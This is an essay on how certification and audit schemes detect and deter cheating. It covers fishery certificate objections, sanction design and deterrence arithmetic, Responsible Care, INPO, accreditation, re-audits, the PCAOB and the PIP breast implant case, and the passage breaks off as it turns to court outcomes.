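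Market samples are useful because the factory can't prepare them for the test. UL Solutions runs a programme for retailers in which a network of people collects goods and sends them to a laboratory. Samples can also expose fraud or mix-ups that happen after the product leaves the certified firm. *A review of formal objections to Marine Stewardship Council fisheries certifications* (Christian, Ainley and colleagues, 2013) cites a DNA test of 36 samples of toothfish sold with the council's label, three of which turned out to be a different species. An audit of the fishery would have missed this if the fish were switched later in the supply chain.

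Continuous measurement, such as a sensor that logs a chimney's emissions every few minutes, covers the time between audits. But someone at the factory can move the sensor or switch it off when emissions are high, so the readings should go directly to the certification body, and an auditor should occasionally check them against readings from a separate instrument.

A scheme needs to define which incidents must be reported and how soon. OSHA requires its laboratories to tell it immediately about any safety hazard that leads them to suspend or withdraw a certification, and about safety recalls they know of. The rules for management systems are vaguer. DTI's examples of what a firm must report are all changes, such as new managers or premises, and don't include accidents. For the valve factory, a scheme owner could require a report within three days of any burst that injures someone.

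The certification body must examine complaints, and someone not previously involved must make or approve the decision. It must keep the complainant's details confidential, but it must also pass valid complaints on to the firm "at an appropriate time", which can expose a whistleblower. If only two people test valves on the night shift, a complaint about faked tests identifies its author even without a name. The certification body should therefore make an unannounced visit before it tells the firm about the complaint, and check other things during the visit so that the reason for it isn't obvious.

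Auditors who have doubts, as the TÜV SÜD engineer did in the Brumadinho case, may also need somewhere to report them. A scheme could give auditors a confidential line to the scheme owner or regulator to use when their employer wants to sign the certificate anyway.

### Objections to fishery certificates

The Marine Stewardship Council (MSC) lets outsiders challenge a certificate before the fishery receives it. Anyone who took part in the assessment can object within 15 working days of the final draft report, according to MSC. An independent adjudicator decides whether the objection has a reasonable chance of success and encourages the parties to reach an agreement. If they can't, the adjudicator holds a hearing and upholds the objection, dismisses it or sends the assessment back to the certification body.

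Christian and colleagues reviewed all 19 formal objections up to the end of 2012. Only one stopped a fishery from being certified. It concerned a mackerel fishery in the Faroe Islands, after the islands had withdrawn from international talks and set their own catch limits. The 17 fisheries certified despite an objection made up 12 percent of certified fisheries but 35 percent of the certified catch. Just over half of that catch came from one pollock fishery in the Bering Sea.

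The legal test helps explain why so few succeeded. An objector has to show a serious irregularity in the process, a mistake about an important fact, a failure to consider important information, or a score that "no reasonable certification body" could have given. *Seafood Stewardship in Crisis* (Jacquet, Pauly and colleagues, 2010) points out that the adjudicator is a lawyer rather than a scientist. An objector can therefore have the better scientific argument and still lose. A new stock assessment that came out during the certification of Pacific hake showed a higher risk of overfishing. The certification body left it out, and the adjudicator decided that the rules allowed this.

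Cost is another obstacle to objecting. The maximum fee was £15,000 until August 2010, when the council cut it to £5,000. A Danish conservation group withdrew its objection to a mussel fishery because of the cost. A fee discourages frivolous objections, but a scheme could refund it whenever the adjudicator sends the assessment back.

Christian and colleagues conclude that the council's principles are too lenient and that certifiers interpret them too generously. Several of them worked for organisations that had filed objections, including Oceana and the Antarctic and Southern Ocean Coalition. These ties are a reason to be cautious about their view that many of the fisheries didn't deserve certificates, but don't affect the count of outcomes.

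The council replied that its critics had misunderstood the purpose of objections. According to Foodservice Footprint's *Sustainable fishing standard attacked by scientists*, it said that adjudicators had sent 9 of the 19 assessments back, which led to 13 new conditions, and that the other fisheries had their scores lowered. The council later counted 46 completed assessments since 2001 in which outsiders had objected. Two fisheries failed to get a certificate, and four in five of the objections changed the assessment. For instance, a North Sea shrimp fishery agreed to do more to protect habitats and other species after talks with environmental groups.

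Both sides' figures can be right, because objections rarely stop a certificate but often lead to changes, ranging from a revised action plan to a refusal. The council's figure also implies that most of the disputed assessments needed correcting. Objectors presumably choose the most doubtful cases, so the share of other assessments that need correcting may be much lower. Independent scientists would have to score the disputed fisheries again to find out whether they met the standard.

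### What to publish

Outsiders can object to a fishery's score only because they can read the reasoning behind it. According to Saving Seafood, the council's certifiers must also publish a draft and the comments of at least two scientific reviewers, and answer concerns in writing. Public scores also let researchers compare certification bodies, as Auld and Renckens did.

Management-system certification, at the other extreme, makes little public. On request, the certification body has to confirm whether a certificate is valid and give the holder's name and location and the certificate's standard and scope. Nearly everything else, including the number of nonconformities, is confidential unless the firm agrees to release it. The certification body, the firm and the complainant decide how much, if any, of a complaint's outcome to make public. UL's inspection reports go to the manufacturer and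 the company that applied for the certification.

There are good reasons for some secrecy. A full report could reveal trade secrets, security weaknesses that hackers could exploit, or the identity of a worker who spoke to the auditor. Firms may also show auditors less if competitors can read the report. Fishery assessments also run to hundreds of pages, which few buyers will read.

A public summary would avoid most of these problems. It should give the scope, the sites visited, the number of days on site, the names of the auditors, and each nonconformity, with its grade and whether it has occurred before. A buyer could then see that the valve factory has had trouble with its gauges three years in a row. Regulators and insurers could read the full report under a confidentiality agreement.

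Publishing audit findings would also give firms a stronger reason to press auditors for fewer and milder findings. A scheme that publishes summaries therefore has a greater need for re-audits, which create some risk for auditors who leniently give firms clean summaries.

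## Sanctions and when they deter

An auditor's finding changes a firm's behaviour only if the firm expects to lose something by failing. A private scheme can withdraw a certificate or enforce a contract, but it needs help from customers, insurers or the state to impose anything harsher.

### What a private scheme can do to a firm

| Sanction | What the firm loses | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline for correction | The cost of fixing the fault | The firm keeps what it saved before the audit |
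| Extra audits at the firm's expense | Fees and managers' time | A large firm hardly notices the cost |
| Smaller scope | The certificate for one site, vessel or product | Buyers may miss the change |
| Suspension | Use of the certificate until it fixes the problem | Customers may be willing to wait |
| Withdrawal | The certificate, and customers who insist on it | A rival scheme may accept the firm |
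| Public naming | Reputation | Firms that the public has never heard of have little to lose |
| Expulsion from a trade association | Contacts, and sometimes business | Many firms can manage without the association |
| Contract penalties, such as damages or a recall | Money and sales | The firm must have agreed to them, and someone may have to sue |

TÜV Austria's *OKcert Monitoring overview 2025* (2026) describes a certification body that uses much of this range of sanctions. It asks firms to correct minor nonconformities promptly. If a fault threatens the credibility of its marks, the body revokes certificates, recalls products or even has them destroyed. It also takes firms that misuse the marks to court.

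McAllister's *Harnessing Private Regulation* (2014) describes enforcement as a frequent weakness of private rules on health, safety and the environment, and cites research showing that few voluntary codes contain explicit sanctions.

Private schemes can't impose fines under law, order plants to close or prosecute managers. Both a private scheme and a government agency recently sanctioned a fuel producer in the United Arab Emirates. In January 2025, ISCC, a private scheme for sustainable fuels, suspended the producer for 48 months for failing to cooperate with its integrity checks. In May, S&P Global reported, a German federal agency permanently blocked the producer from the national biofuels database for issuing fraudulent proofs of sustainability. ISCC's suspension applies only to its own scheme, whereas the producer presumably can't avoid the German block by finding another certifier.

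### Starting gently and escalating

In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite argued that a regulator should begin with persuasion and turn to harsher measures only if a firm doesn't respond. They drew the measures as a pyramid, with persuasion at the wide base because most cases should end there. The higher levels are warnings, fines, prosecution and finally loss of the licence to operate. When the firm starts to cooperate, the regulator moves back down.

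This approach, called graduated enforcement, saves the regulator money. It also avoids treating honest mistakes as crimes, since doing so might teach firms to hide them. But it depends on the severe sanctions at the top of the pyramid, because a reluctant firm listens to persuasion when it knows those sanctions could follow.

Private schemes follow a similar sequence, from a deadline for fixing the problem to an extra audit, suspension and withdrawal, but they mostly lack fines in the middle. A deadline costs the firm almost nothing beyond the repair, while a suspension could ruin it, so a certification body may choose the deadline in a moderately serious case. Scheme owners can add some intermediate penalties by contract. For example, the valve factory could agree in advance to pay for two unannounced audits whenever auditors find the same major nonconformity twice.

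Escalating sanctions also do little to deter a first offence. If a factory expects only a deadline for fixing the problem the first time auditors catch it, it can break the rule until caught and keep the savings. That is tolerable for late calibration but not for faked pressure tests. A scheme could reasonably suspend a firm immediately for falsifying records, bribing an auditor, refusing entry or knowingly endangering lives.

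### When cheating pays

A firm that cares only about money will comply if it expects to lose more by cheating than it saves:

**chance of detection × chance of losing the certificate once detected × value of the certificate > saving from cheating**

Suppose the valve factory can save $400,000 over the three years of its certificate by skipping some pressure tests. Auditors have a 30 percent chance of detecting this. If they do, the certification body withdraws the certificate in 20 percent of cases. The certificate is worth $5 million to the factory. The expected loss is 0.30 × 0.20 × $5 million, or $300,000, so the factory gains an average of $100,000 by cheating.

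To deter it, the certification body would have to withdraw the certificate in more than about 27 percent of detected cases ($400,000 / (0.30 × $5 million) = 0.267). Or auditors could raise the chance of detection above 40 percent. Smaller increases in both would also work. For example, 35 percent detection and 23 percent withdrawal give an expected loss of $402,500. Better detection usually means paying for more audits, whereas withdrawing more certificates mainly requires the certification body to accept losing some clients.

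Suspension can also make up the difference. Suppose the body also suspends the factory in half of the detected cases, and each suspension costs the factory $1 million in lost orders. This adds $150,000 to the expected loss, bringing it to $450,000. Cheating then no longer pays, even though withdrawals are as rare as before.

The certificate's value to the factory limits how much the threat of losing it can deter cheating. That value is the profit the factory would lose if its customers left, which is much less than its total sales. If a rival scheme would certify the factory within three months, the loss may be only three months' profit on those customers' orders. If the certificate is worth less than about $1.3 million, cheating would be profitable even if every detected cheat lost its certificate. A scheme in that position has to detect more cheating, add contract penalties or rely on a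 public regulator.

Auditors' mistakes also weaken deterrence. If an honest factory had a 2 percent chance of wrongly losing its certificate, its expected loss would be $100,000. The certification body would then have to withdraw certificates in a third of detected cases, rather than 27 percent, to make cheating the worse choice.

The formula assumes that managers know the odds and weigh them rationally. Many comply because they don't want a faulty valve to kill someone, and others may cheat for this year's bonus and ignore what could happen in year three. The formula is therefore more useful for identifying schemes in which cheating is obviously profitable than for predicting how many firms will cheat.

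### Why schemes seldom withdraw certificates

A certification body that withdraws a large client's certificate loses that client's fees, while every other certification body shares the benefit to the label's reputation. Scheme owners can counter this disincentive by penalising certification bodies that keep clients they should have dropped.

Scheme owners face a similar problem, because large members can leave. In 2025, according to headlines in Global Wood Markets Info, most of the state forest in Saxony dropped FSC certification, and the forestry company Holmen considered doing so. The headlines give no reasons, so they aren't evidence that strict enforcement drove anyone away. But a scheme owner that can lose members this large has to consider how they would react to harsher sanctions, especially if a rival scheme would accept them.

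Withdrawing a certificate can also hurt people who did nothing wrong. If a clothing factory loses its certificate and then its main customer over locked fire exits, its workers may lose their jobs. Suppliers and customers further along the chain lose business. A certification body may reasonably prefer to keep the factory in the scheme and get the exits unlocked. But if it always does this, factories learn that they can break the rules without losing their certificates.

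Companies that write codes of conduct for their own suppliers have another reason to be lenient. McAllister notes that strict enforcement raises costs, and companies buy from distant suppliers to lower them. Pressure from campaigners may also fade once a company has adopted a code.

The Marine Stewardship Council's *Progress and Partnership in Sustainable Seafood* lists 624 certified fisheries and 39 suspended ones for 2025–26, so about 6 percent of the combined total were under suspension. But the suspended fisheries accounted for only 0.1 percent of the world's marine catch, compared with 18.4 percent for the certified ones, so they were far smaller on average. Small fisheries may find it harder to pay for improvements, or certification bodies may hesitate to suspend their largest clients, but these totals aren't enough to distinguish between the two explanations.

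The Sustainable Biomass Program, which certifies wood pellets and chips for fuel, had 405 certificate holders at the end of 2025. Missed deadlines are easy to prove, and five holders were suspended for missing the one for adopting a new version of the standard, according to Bioenergy Insight's *SBP reports 19% volume growth as certified biomass tops 22 million tonnes*.

Fraud takes more work to prove. FSC and the organisation that oversees its certification bodies had to investigate a plywood supply chain to establish that companies had inflated their volumes of certified wood and sold the excess in Europe. FSC's *Action on potential fraud in plywood supply chains* reports two suspended and four terminated certificates. In 2025, companies that process or trade wood held 68,037 FSC certificates, according to FSC's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), so FSC can investigate only a small share of them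 this closely.

A low rate of certificate withdrawal could mean that firms comply because they believe the threat of losing certification, or that certification bodies overlook serious failures. Re-audits would help show which explanation is correct.

### Responsible Care, a programme without sanctions

The best-known evidence on programmes that have rules but no way to enforce them comes from the US chemical industry. In 1984, a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the whole industry's reputation. The Chemical Manufacturers Association, its main US trade association, adopted the Responsible Care programme in October 1989 and required all its members to join.

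*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) describes the programme as it then worked. It had ten guiding principles and six codes, with more than 100 management practices, but firms set their own targets. A firm could meet the requirement to keep reducing waste by using less paper in its offices. Each firm assessed its own progress once a year and its chief executive signed the result, but no outside auditor had to check it. A board member of the association called its approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel members but had never expelled one for failing to meet the requirements.

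King and Lenox tested whether members cut their toxic emissions faster than other chemical firms. They used the emissions reports that US factories must file with the government, covering 3,606 facilities and about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, counting a pound of the most toxic as much as 5,000 pounds of the least toxic. They then compared each facility's emissions with the amount expected for its size and branch of the industry.

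Members polluted more than was typical for their branch of the industry when the programme began, and they improved more slowly than non-members. The industry as a whole cut its weighted emissions by nearly half over the decade. Its progress sped up after 1990, but members continued at roughly their earlier pace.

The finding that members did worse is less certain than the finding that the programme gave them no visible advantage. When King and Lenox allowed for lasting differences between firms, the gap was no longer statistically significant. That method estimates the effect of membership only from firms that joined or left during the period, and few did. Members may also have reported their emissions more fully than other firms did. The study covered only emissions, so the programme could have improved emergency planning or prevented accidents without affecting the results.

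King and Lenox suggest that membership helped hide bad firms, because outsiders found it harder to single them out once good and bad firms displayed the same commitment. Economists call it adverse selection when poor performers join to look like good ones, and moral hazard when members make less effort because nobody checks. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, adds free riding, in which a firm benefits from the industry's better reputation without doing its share of the work.

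The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, which investigated the 2010 spill, cited an analysis that attributed Responsible Care's success to informal pressure, as executives of leading firms confronted laggards at industry meetings. Such pressure may well have existed, but it evidently didn't make members cut their emissions faster than non-members.

By 2002, the association had replaced its old codes with a management system and introduced a mandatory security programme with third-party verification, according to an industry representative quoted in Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). Chemical Processing, a trade magazine, later described compliance and auditing as mandatory features of the programme. King, citing a federal report, credits the research with a direct role in the reform (Tuck School of Business, *The Promise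 and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*).

Data ending in 1996 can't show whether the audits made members cleaner. Audits raise the chance of detection, but a firm has little to fear if detection carries no penalty. McAllister found in 2014 that the chemical associations running the programme in 55 countries had rarely, if ever, revoked a company's status in 25 years, and that most still didn't require outside audits.

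### How nuclear operators put pressure on one another

US electricity companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in December 1979 in response to another disaster, the partial meltdown of a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania nine months earlier. The companies fund INPO and their chief executives sit on its board, so it is far from an independent third party. Yet its members have had far more reason to fear a bad result than members of Responsible Care did.

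As the oil spill commission described it in 2011, INPO sent a team of about 20 people to inspect each nuclear site for two weeks every two years, or roughly 200 person-days per inspection. A third of the team were permanent inspectors. The rest were on loan from the industry, and visiting peers never came from the company being inspected. INPO then graded the site from 1, the best, to 5, which meant problems serious enough to trigger a shutdown.

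Each year, INPO's president gathered the chief executives of all 26 operating companies in a private room and told them every site's grade. An executive whose plant got a 4 had to explain it in front of the others. At a dinner with a wider audience, INPO named only the plants with the top grade. Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010) quotes the chairman of American Electric Power, who said he always knew what was happening at his two reactors but was less clear about two of his coal-fired units.

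The grades also affected insurance costs, because the industry's mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, could see them and charged lower premiums for the best plants. Wallace (2011), in *Creation of Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO)*, notes that they affected the extent of coverage too. No company had ever left INPO. One that did would have had to show the insurer that it had equally good oversight from elsewhere, and would probably have risked losing its insurance.

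Beyond the insurer, INPO could turn to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that can shut down a reactor. INPO kept its reports confidential but told the NRC about serious problems at particular plants. From December 1984, INPO's inspectors reported widespread failings at Philadelphia Electric's Peach Bottom plant, where employees were sleeping on the job. The company's response didn't satisfy INPO, and the NRC ordered the plant to shut down. When the company submitted a recovery plan, a panel convened by INPO condemned it, and several top executives lost their jobs in 1988. The case gave INPO a reputation for power, but the executives left more than three years after the first reports, and the reactors stopped only when a public regulator ordered it.

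The industry's record improved greatly. Wallace, a former executive of a nuclear operator, reports that automatic emergency shutdowns fell from about seven a year at a typical plant in the 1980s to about zero by 2011, and that radiation exposure fell to a sixth of its earlier level. It is unclear how much of this INPO caused, because every operator belonged to it, leaving no comparison group, and the NRC regulated the same plants throughout. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaigning group, has criticised some inspections as not rigorous enough and questioned whether an industry-funded body can be impartial. Outsiders can't easily check these criticisms because the reports are secret.

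INPO still works in much the same way. Its head of industry strategy said in *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (Gallier, 2026) that just under 70 percent of plants were in the category needing the least attention, and that the goal was 90 percent by 2030.

### Which conditions made the pressure work

Nuclear operators had an unusually strong reason to care how the worst of them performed. After Three Mile Island, according to Wallace, companies cancelled 100 planned plants, and a second accident could have hurt every operator again. There were also few enough operators to meet in one room. King and Lenox, drawing on research by Joseph Rees, add that government regulation limited competition between them. A company therefore gave up little by helping another run its reactors safely.

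Leaving INPO was hard, and its inspectors knew the plants, partly because it matched industry salaries and could hire people who understood them. In the formula's terms, detection was likely, a bad grade was nearly certain to bring some loss, and that loss could include the right to run the plant. Because this evidence comes from one industry, nobody can say how much each condition contributed, but King and Lenox consider the NRC's power to punish a likely reason INPO succeeded where Responsible Care did not.

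The oil spill commission recommended a similar institute for offshore drilling, but advised against copying INPO in every respect. Oil companies are more varied than nuclear operators, drill in changing locations and have proprietary technology that they want to hide from competitors. They also worry that cooperation could bring antitrust claims. The commission wanted the institute to be separate from the industry's lobbying association, and insisted that it supplement government oversight. As a warning, it cited electricity companies that had managed their toxic coal ash under a voluntary plan after political opposition blocked regulation. In 2008, a dam in Tennessee gave way and released more than a billion gallons of the ash.

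Some of INPO's advantages may be weakening within nuclear power itself. New companies are developing competing reactor designs with private investors' money, and INPO has had little contact with some of them, particularly the makers of very small reactors. It is now drafting confidentiality agreements with some developers so that they will talk to it.

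## Checking the auditors

Every sanction against a firm starts with an auditor's finding, so a lenient auditor can shield a firm from all of them. Auditors therefore need to expect to lose something themselves if they file false reports. McAllister argues that a government that relies on private auditors has to take on the job of "auditing the auditors". Most private schemes leave much of that job to an accreditation body.

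### Accreditation step by step

Suppose a new certification body wants to issue ISO 9001 certificates to valve makers. Accreditation bodies work to ISO/IEC 17011, and the process usually goes like this:

1. **Application.** The certification body states which standards, industries and countries it wants to cover, and sends its procedures and its auditors' qualifications.
2. **Office assessment.** Assessors visit its head office. They ask how it calculates audit time, how it decides that an auditor knows enough about valves, who makes the decisions on certificates and what it does about complaints.
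3. **File review.** The assessors pick some clients and follow each file from the application to the certificate. They might find that the body cut an audit from ten days to six, or accepted "retrain staff" as a remedy for a major nonconformity.
4. **Witnessed audit.** An assessor goes along to a real audit and watches without taking part. The assessor can see whether the auditors choose their own samples and whether they notice the idle test rig.
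5. **Decision.** People who did not carry out the assessment decide whether to grant accreditation, and for which standards and industries.
6. **Monitoring and renewal.** Accreditation runs for up to five years before a full reassessment, with no more than two years between assessments along the way.
7. **Suspension or withdrawal.** If the body doesn't correct serious failings, the accreditation body can remove an industry from its scope, suspend it or withdraw its accreditation. Clients who need an accredited certificate then have to find another certification body, including clients who did nothing wrong.

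These checks are better at catching incompetence than dishonesty. A file shows only what the auditor wrote down, so a well-written false report looks the same as a true one. Witnessed audits have the same weakness as announced factory visits, because auditors who know they are being watched will interview more workers and inspect more of the site than usual. A certification body that does 2,000 audits a year may also have an assessor present at only a handful.

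### Who pays the accreditor

A certification body pays the accreditation body that assesses it, typically through an application fee, a daily rate for assessors and an annual charge. This can create the same conflict of interest as when a firm pays its auditor. An accreditation body loses income if it suspends a large certification body, and certification bodies that can choose between accreditation bodies may prefer a lenient one.

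EU law deals with the second problem by allowing only one national accreditation body per member state. This body has to be non-profit and can't compete with accreditors in other countries, and certification bodies generally have to use the one in their own country. In the United States, several accreditation bodies compete for some of the same clients. A monopoly prevents certification bodies from shopping around, but it doesn't remove the loss of fees, and a certification body with a slow or unreasonable accreditor can't switch to another.

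Accreditation bodies evaluate one another. Their evaluators know the work well, but they have a reason to be lenient because their peers will soon evaluate them in turn. Adding another layer of oversight wouldn't help much, since people in each higher layer are further from the factory and see less of it. Someone has to go back to the factory and check whether the auditor's report was true.

### How large a penalty has to be

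A re-audit does this directly. Suppose a certification body earns $50,000 a year from a factory that deserves to fail. If the body reports honestly, the factory leaves, and the body loses five years of fees, or $250,000. If it files a false report, it keeps the fees but pays a penalty if a re-audit exposes it. Honesty is the better choice financially when:

**chance of a re-audit × penalty > $250,000**

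| Share of audits re-audited | Penalty needed | Cost of re-audits, spread over all audits, if each costs $20,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | $12.5 million | $400 per audit |
| 5% | $5 million | $1,000 per audit |
| 10% | $2.5 million | $2,000 per audit |
| 20% | $1.25 million | $4,000 per audit |

A penalty of $12.5 million is 250 times the annual fee, and few private schemes could collect it. A certification body worth $3 million can't lose more than that, so a larger penalty has no additional effect. If the recheck rate were 20 percent, the share of readings that researchers rechecked in Gujarat, the penalty would be $1.25 million, which a contract could plausibly include. A scheme owner can also use loss of accreditation as the penalty, which may cost a large body far more than $1.25 million. But losing accreditation over one false report would be so drastic that the body may not believe it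 will happen.

The sum leaves out a good deal, and the omissions don't all point the same way:

- Re-audits miss things. If a re-audit exposes only half of false reports, the penalty has to double.
- A factory that stays bad needs a new false report every year. With 2 percent of audits re-audited, the chance that at least one of five reports gets a re-audit is 9.6 percent, and a penalty of about $2.6 million would be enough.
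- Future fees are worth less than fees today. At a discount rate of 10 percent a year, the five years of fees are worth about $190,000, which brings the $12.5 million down to $9.5 million.
- Other clients may leave if the body is caught lying, or may leave because it has become strict.
- The employee who writes the report doesn't receive the $250,000 or pay the penalty. They may care more about their bonus, their licence or their conscience.
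- A re-audit can wrongly discredit an honest report, for example because the factory changed in the meantime. If the penalty is enormous, careful auditors may refuse risky clients altogether.

The last point is a strong argument for frequent re-audits with moderate penalties, even though they cost more. The scheme owner also learns from frequent re-audits how often reports are wrong, which it would not learn from a rare, huge penalty.

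### Comparing auditors' results

Comparing pass rates costs much less than re-auditing, because the scheme owner already has the data. Suppose 90 percent of firms in a scheme pass, and one auditor has passed all 40 of its clients. An auditor with average clients and average standards would do that only about 1.5 percent of the time, so the record looks suspicious. But in a scheme with 100 honest auditors of this size, one or two would have a perfect record by chance, and this auditor may also have better clients. An unusual pass rate is therefore a good reason to re-audit some of the auditor's work, but isn't enough to punish anyone.

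Other patterns in the data can be more informative than the pass rate, such as readings that cluster just below a legal limit, reports with identical wording, or audits that one person seems to have carried out in two cities on the same day. But if every auditor is equally lenient, none stands out. A scheme owner should therefore choose some re-audits at random, so auditors can't avoid them by keeping their figures close to the average.

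### Peer review and unearned security reports

Accountants have long used peer review, in which one accounting firm examines another's work. Firms in the programme run by the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) need a review every three years, according to its *Peer Review Summary* (2025). The reviewer is an expert but belongs to the same profession, and the reviewed firm usually chooses and pays them. The best-known embarrassment for peer review came in early 2002, when Arthur Andersen announced that it had passed a review by its competitor Deloitte, about a month after the energy company Enron, whose accounts Andersen audited, went bankrupt.

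Confidentiality can also keep the results from the authorities. A New York state committee oversees peer review, but the body that runs the programme for most New York firms gives it only limited information, according to the New York State Education Department (2026). The committee's staff have had to look for other sources. The committee still referred significantly more firms for discipline in 2025, after a change in state rules.

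A dispute over SOC 2 reports on data security is now testing peer review. Some firms sell software that collects the evidence for these reports, and the firms can also introduce customers to an auditor. In March 2026, an anonymous whistleblower accused one of them, the start-up Delve, of fabricating evidence and sending customers to audit firms that approved reports without real checks. Delve denies this, saying that independent auditors are responsible for the opinions and that the supposedly pre-filled evidence consisted of standard templates, according to IANS Research's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026). Several customers, including the software company Lovable, said they were moving to rival platforms, according to Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal*.

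The accusation remains unproven, but the business arrangement carries a risk even if everyone at Delve behaved honestly. An auditor who gets most of their clients through one software company has a reason to please that company as well as the client, and the software company wants reports quickly. The accountants' institute is taking the wider problem seriously. Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* describes new guidance for reviewers as the volume of this work grows, and Journal of Accountancy's *The risks of quick‑turn SOC engagements and what CPAs should know* warns of ethical risks in dealings with software vendors. A review every three years is slow for this purpose, because a firm could issue hundreds of worthless reports before its first review.

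### The US audit regulator

After Enron collapsed, Congress stopped relying on peer review for the auditors of listed companies. In 2002 it created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects those auditors, publishes the results and can fine them. Audited companies and brokers fund the PCAOB through a compulsory fee, so an audit firm can't withhold payment or choose another inspector. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial regulator, appoints the PCAOB's board and approves its budget.

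The PCAOB inspects the largest audit firms every year and most others every three years. Its main measure is the share of inspected audits with a serious deficiency, meaning the auditor signed an opinion without enough evidence to support it. A deficiency doesn't mean the company's accounts were wrong. Inspectors pick many audits that look risky, so the rate doesn't represent audits in general.

The figures for the four largest firms (Deloitte, Ernst & Young, KPMG and PwC) have changed a lot. Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary Inspection Results Show Improvement for Large Audit Firms This Year* gives the rates up to 2024, and Flook (2026), in *Big Four Firms Show Significant Improvement in PCAOB Audit Inspection Results*, gives the latest, which the PCAOB published on 13 August 2026:

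| Year of inspection | Big Four audits with a serious deficiency |
|---|---|
| 2020 | 12% |
| 2021 | 16% |
| 2022 | 26% |
| 2023 | 26% |
| 2024 | 20% |
| 2025 | 8% |

In 2025, inspectors found faults in 5 percent of the audits they examined at Deloitte, 5 percent at Ernst & Young, 9 percent at PwC and 13 percent at KPMG. The rates at the next two firms, BDO and Grant Thornton, were 34 and 33 percent. Bloomberg Government's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026) reports that inspectors also found faults in 66 percent of the audits of brokerage firms they examined.

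Either the big firms improved remarkably or the regulator, the PCAOB, became less strict. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026) argues that there is reason to suspect the regulator became less strict. Ernst & Young's deficiency rate fell from 37 percent in 2023 to 28 percent and then to 5 percent. With about 64 audits inspected per firm, the chance of a drop as large as the last one through luck alone is about 1 in 6,000. If the earlier trend had continued, the four firms' combined rate would have been 14 to 17 percent. The PCAOB had published a study to explain the previous year's smaller improvement, but said nothing about this one.

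The dates on the reports are odd too. A year earlier, all four had the same date. This time, two were dated 21 May, one 12 June and one 22 July. Audit firms can challenge a draft report before the board, so the board may have removed findings that its inspectors had proposed. The law keeps that process secret, and the blogger admits that this explanation is speculation based on other speculation.

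The suspicion is reasonable, but earlier figures weaken it somewhat. The rate was 12 percent in 2020, so 8 percent is less unusual than it looks beside the 26 percent of 2023. The rate more than doubled in two years and then fell by two-thirds in the next two, which may partly reflect how hard inspectors looked in each period. To tell whether the audits or the inspections changed, the PCAOB could have a second team re-inspect a random sample of audits, using the same method every year.

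The PCAOB has become weaker. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have abolished it, but the Senate removed that provision. The SEC has since replaced all but one of the board's members. Over the past year, the board's budget was cut by 9 percent and its staff by about 5 percent, according to Canadian Accountant. The board brought 37 disciplinary cases against auditors in 2025, down from 51 the year before, and its fines fell by half to $17.6 million, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Enforcement Plunges Under Interim Watchdog Leader* (2026). That total was still above the average for 2020 to 2024, according to JD Supra's *Executive Summary of Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) Enforcement Activity*. A $12.5 million penalty for a single report would be unrealistic, since it would equal about 70 percent of the board's fines for all of 2025.

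In July 2026, the PCAOB named a 12-member council to advise it on changing its inspections. Among other subjects, the council will consider how to focus inspections on firms' systems of quality control, according to Center for Audit Quality (2026). Inspecting these systems could reveal a problem that affects hundreds of audits at once. But if inspectors open fewer individual audit files, PCAOB inspections may have the same weakness as a management-system certificate.

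The board has one sanction that private schemes could easily copy. It keeps its criticisms of a firm's quality control confidential for 12 months and publishes them only if the firm hasn't fixed the problems by then, which gives the firm a reason to fix them. In September 2026, it published the criticisms from two firms' reports (PCAOB, 2026).

### The PIP breast implants

Courts can also order auditors to pay compensation. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) sold about a million substandard silicone breast implants worldwide between 2001 and 2010. To sell them in the EU, it needed approval from a notified body, a certification body that a member state has designated to check products under EU law. PIP hired TÜV Rheinland, a German company separate from TÜV SÜD, the certifier in the Brumadinho case.

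TÜV Rheinland had to assess PIP's quality system, examine the design of the implants and carry out periodic audits. The design file specified a medical gel supplied by NuSil. From October 2002, PIP filled many implants with a cheaper gel of its own, made from industrial silicone. TÜV Rheinland approved the quality system again in 2004 and 2007 and the design in 2004 and 2009. French government inspectors discovered the industrial gel in March 2010.

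Cour de cassation (2023), a ruling by France's highest civil court, describes how the fraud worked. PIP deleted records of the unapproved ingredients from its purchasing database, and employees hid the gel only when they knew an audit was coming. But PIP never falsified its records of NuSil purchases. Those purchases fell sharply after 2002, and in 2004 PIP bought no NuSil gel, yet it made about 20,000 implants that were supposed to contain it. At a typical 300 grams each, those implants would have needed about six tonnes of gel.

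The auditors had looked at PIP's purchasing department during their visits from November 2004 on. They could have compared gel purchases with implants produced, or asked NuSil how much it had delivered. Either check would have revealed the problem.

TÜV Rheinland replied that the comparison was harder than it sounds, because PIP bought many materials for many products and an auditor would have had to separate out one gel and allow for existing stock and cancelled orders. TÜV Rheinland also argued that the implants' reported rupture rate had been about average until late 2009, so it had no reason to look more closely. It told Medical Xpress (2018) that the fraud was "undetectable". In *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case* (2023), TÜV Rheinland says that its role was to verify procedures, not to test finished implants, and points out that the criminal courts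 treated it as a victim of the fraud.

The company is right that a notified body doesn't normally have to make unannounced visits, examine products or go through business records. The EU's Court of Justice ruled this in 2017, but added that if there is evidence that a device may not comply, the body has to take all the steps needed. The French courts decided that a year with no gel purchases was such evidence. The argument that PIP was skilled at hiding its gel is weak on this point, because PIP left the incriminating records unaltered.

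Courts in different countries have reached very different results:

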